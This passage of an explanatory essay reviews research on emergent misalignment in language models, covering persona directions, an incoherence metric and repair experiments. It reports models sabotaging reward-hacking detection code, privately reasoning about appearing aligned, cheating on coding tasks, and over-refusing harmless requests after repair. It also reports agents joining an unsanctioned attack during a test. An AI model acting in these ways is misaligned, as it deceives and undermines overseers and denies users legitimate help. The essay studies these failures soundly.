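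Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways the training had not rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses included private reasoning about how to appear aligned. Safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent.

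In one comparison, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It kept cheating, but its other misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. As with the security course, the same behavior led to much less misalignment elsewhere when the training context made it legitimate. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduces both the spread of misalignment and the benefit of this instruction in a separate, publicly available training setup, with four or five training runs per condition.

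OpenAI found a narrower spread of misbehavior. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but it became more likely to deceive, make things up and sabotage oversight. The test counted only malicious intent and support for illegal or unethical acts, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's results may differ partly because they define misalignment differently. Still, a model can gain several related faults without becoming generally malicious.

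### A shared direction inside the network

As a network processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A direction is a pattern of increases and decreases in those numbers. Researchers can add a direction to the activations or remove it and see how the model's behavior changes. This gives better evidence of causation than a correlation does.

In June 2025 Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues used this method on versions of Qwen2.5-14B, an openly available model. They extracted a direction from one misaligned version, and removing it from versions trained on other harmful datasets sharply reduced misalignment in those as well. They also built a misaligned version by adding only nine very small sets of weights to the original model. Six of these contributed to general misalignment, while two contributed mainly to misalignment on the subject of the training data.

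*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests the same model before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmful data from four unrelated subjects involved the same small group of activation directions, which existed in the model before any harmful training. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the model without any fine-tuning raised it to as high as 45.4%. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects also increased broad misalignment, as one would expect if examples from different subjects reinforced a common cause.

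A network might learn the broad fault because it is easier to learn than the narrow one. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), later work by Soligo's team supports this explanation. Zhang and colleagues trained their model on bad financial advice and varied how fast it learned over the course of training. They found no version that learned the advice equally well and was substantially less misaligned elsewhere.

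### One persona or several

Wang and colleagues looked for a more interpretable cause in GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after harmful fine-tuning and tested which ones changed the model's behavior. The feature with the strongest effect was active on text by morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Increasing it made the original model misaligned, and reducing it made misaligned models behave better. The change in its activity separated every misaligned model in their comparison from every aligned one.

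The toxic persona was one of ten features with strong effects, and several of the others concerned sarcasm. Models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control or violated privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. No model's pattern of misbehavior matched the effect of any single feature.

Vetter and colleagues found similar variety. In one model, the three strongest features produced delusions of grandeur, rigid moral rules about gender, and calls for mass mobilization in response to the same prompt. Only 20% of the features the team selected as promising caused any misalignment. Some features that strongly caused misalignment could not cure it across all three training subjects, so misaligned answers can apparently arise in different ways.

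A model with a consistent misaligned persona should also describe itself as misaligned, unless it is hiding its misalignment. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned one model on six harmful subjects. Some versions that behaved harmfully described themselves that way when asked, while others called themselves aligned. Those that called themselves aligned could be lying, but they could equally have learned to give harmful answers without any change in how they describe themselves. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to portray different characters, which become cruder and more alike.

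Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) present the strongest challenge to a shared cause in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They found no general misalignment direction that transferred between models and concluded that the effect differs from a persona change. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, misalignment was stronger when a question's activations in the original model were closer to those of the training data (the correlation between distance and misalignment averaged −0.73). This looks more like a habit that weakens in unfamiliar situations than a goal that applies everywhere. The best evidence for a shared direction comes from versions of one model, Qwen2.5-14B, so the finding may be less general than the first results suggested.

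### The same mistake or a different one each time

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, took a different approach and measured how consistent a model's ordinary errors are. Their coauthors included Sohl-Dickstein, whose survey on intelligence and coherence appeared earlier. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

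Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one. Variance is how much its individual answers differ from that average. Incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / error

For a set of questions, the researchers add up the variance and the error separately, then divide the total variance by the total error. A score of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and a score of 1 means its errors cancel out on average.

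Suppose a model answers a question with options A, B, C and D ten times. It chooses A, the correct answer, four times and B six times. If each answer is written with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, the model's average answer is (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0) and the correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). The squared distance between them is 0.6² + 0.6², so bias² is 0.72. Each A answer has a squared distance of 0.72 from the average, and each B answer has one of 0.32, so the variance is 0.4 × 0.72 + 0.6 × 0.32, or 0.48. The total error is the sum of bias² and variance, 1.2, and the incoherence is 0.48/1.2, or 0.4.

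| Ten answers (A is correct) | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ten times | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| A four times, B six times | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.20 | 0.4 |
| A four times, B, C and D twice each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.20 | 0.6 |
| A nine times, B once | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.9 |

The example uses squared error because it is easy to calculate by hand. Hägele and colleagues mainly used a logarithmic version for multiple-choice questions but report similar results with other versions.

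The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The models were more incoherent on questions they took longer to reason about. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers compared answers to the same question. Answers with longer-than-usual reasoning were more incoherent than those with shorter reasoning, although about as many were correct.

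This does not show that reasoning longer makes a model incoherent, because unusually long reasoning may instead be a sign that the model is unsure. When the researchers raised the limit on how much a model could reason, accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers also reduced incoherence, but it can't correct an irreversible action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

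Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed the same or rose noisily. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer moving step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the results support Sohl-Dickstein's earlier prediction of accidents rather than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

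### Stable goals behind varied errors

A model can have a stable goal and still score as highly incoherent. In the last row of the table, the model gives the right answer nine times and B once. Even if B were deliberate sabotage, attempted only when the model expected to go undetected, the model's incoherence would still be 0.9. In general, if a model gives one particular wrong answer with probability p and is otherwise correct, its incoherence with squared error is 1 − p, so a model that sabotages less often scores as more incoherent.

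The same arithmetic means incoherence can rise just because a model makes fewer errors. This effect does not explain all the results, since the larger Qwen3 models were more accurate and less incoherent on easy questions.

Varied actions can also serve one aim, as when a chess player uses different openings to win. A wrong answer on a science test usually reflects missing knowledge, and even a model with a firm goal would have to guess when it didn't know the answer. Consistent errors can also occur without a hidden purpose, as when a model has high bias because it repeats a common misconception.

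Hägele and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Their tasks had clear correct answers and, they believe, no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what developers wanted. Where there is such a mismatch, they expect it to cause most of the error as models improve. On open-ended safety questions, they could measure how much the answers varied but not how far the answers were from a correct one. The study is therefore evidence that models do not pursue a wrong goal on every attempt at these tasks, but much weaker evidence about whether a model would act on such a goal only occasionally.

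### Competition inside a small network

An older experiment examined competition within one network directly. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on modular addition, which works like arithmetic on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Networks often solve such problems by arranging the numbers in circles, with neighboring numbers placed side by side or several steps apart. With 59 numbers, there are 29 possible circles.

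At the start of training, a network's random weights contained a faint version of every circle. Usually only three to five survived, and the rest faded almost to nothing. Circles that were stronger at the start or grew faster in the first few steps were more likely to survive. When the researchers strengthened one circle well above the others before training, it survived nearly every time. More circles survived when the network had more numbers to represent each input. Fewer survived when the researchers increased weight decay, a standard setting that steadily shrinks all the weights.

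The surviving circles also depended on one another. When the team removed all but one circle from a trained network, the network could not add correctly. With two circles it still made many errors, and with three it made almost none. Equations describing how the circles changed during training suggested that some pairs helped each other and others competed.

These circles all performed the same task correctly, so their competition does not show that harmful and harmless goals compete in a large model. Ding and colleagues studied only modular addition, where researchers already knew which representations to look for. In 2025 Aaditya Singh, Andrew Saxe and colleagues found a similar mixture in small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. One strategy for using examples in the prompt appeared early and later gave way to another, but the two shared some circuits. The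 earlier strategy can therefore help build the one that replaces it, which does not happen when one subclone simply outgrows another.

### Repairing one failure at a time

Repairing a model can also test whether its faults have a common cause. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on correct health advice. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.5% of its answers on the main test were misaligned. Training on good examples from one subject had largely reversed the broad misalignment caused by training on another, which favors a shared cause.

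But a repair can be incomplete. *Knowingly Wrong* describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which models given later training on harmless data showed no signs of misalignment on general tests, but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original harmful training data. A test with too narrow a range of prompts can miss such a fault, much as one biopsy can miss a subclone.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent and test training methods against ten failures that arise in ordinary models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. In the main experiments, the agents worked on one failure at a time. The tests covered the model's general abilities but not the other nine failures, so they can't show whether repairing one failure affects the rest.

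The experiments show how narrow a repair can be. In one run, the agents tried to stop a model from obeying instructions hidden in the data it was processing, but they measured success with only one test. The best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score on that test. On two other tests of the same fault, it closed 2.0% of the gap in one and widened the gap by 11.9% in the other. What researchers classify as one failure may consist of several behaviors.

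In two further runs, the agents worked on ten failures at once in larger models. They produced 340 modified versions of a model with 32 billion weights and 227 of one with 72 billion. All ten failures improved in 116 of the smaller model's versions and 141 of the larger one's. Assistance with harmful activities got worse most often, in 135 versions of the smaller model and 51 of the larger. A check for significant deterioration in any of the ten rejected only two versions of the smaller model and none of the larger. Chen and colleagues conclude that fixing one of these failures did not measurably worsen another.

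This is good evidence that the ten repairs are compatible, but weak evidence that the failures share a cause. Because the agents were rewarded for improvement on all ten failures, they could have trained away ten separate habits together. To test for a common cause, researchers would need to repair one failure alone and measure the other nine.

The main drawback was that models began refusing harmless requests. Excessive refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections in the smaller model and 84 of the 90 in the larger one. The smaller model's highest-scoring version closed more of the gap than the best acceptable version on nine of the ten failures, but it refused too often. General caution can therefore reduce many separate faults at once without removing the cause of any of them.

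### Why copies of a model are not subclones

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an unsanctioned attack during a test the month before. Agents that act together may have the same goal from training or may influence one another through messages, and we can't tell which happened here from the number that joined.

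Such a group differs from a subclone that makes up 58% of a tumor because a subclone has its own mutations, but the copies that misbehave have the same weights as the rest. They act differently because they receive different instructions and messages, and because a model normally chooses its words partly at random. A copy that refused to take part might join if someone restarted it with another copy's messages.

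A fault in the weights is more like a truncal mutation, since every copy has it even if few ever misbehave. Removing the copies that misbehaved would leave the fault in all the others, whereas killing every cell of a subclone would eliminate the mutations found only in that subclone.
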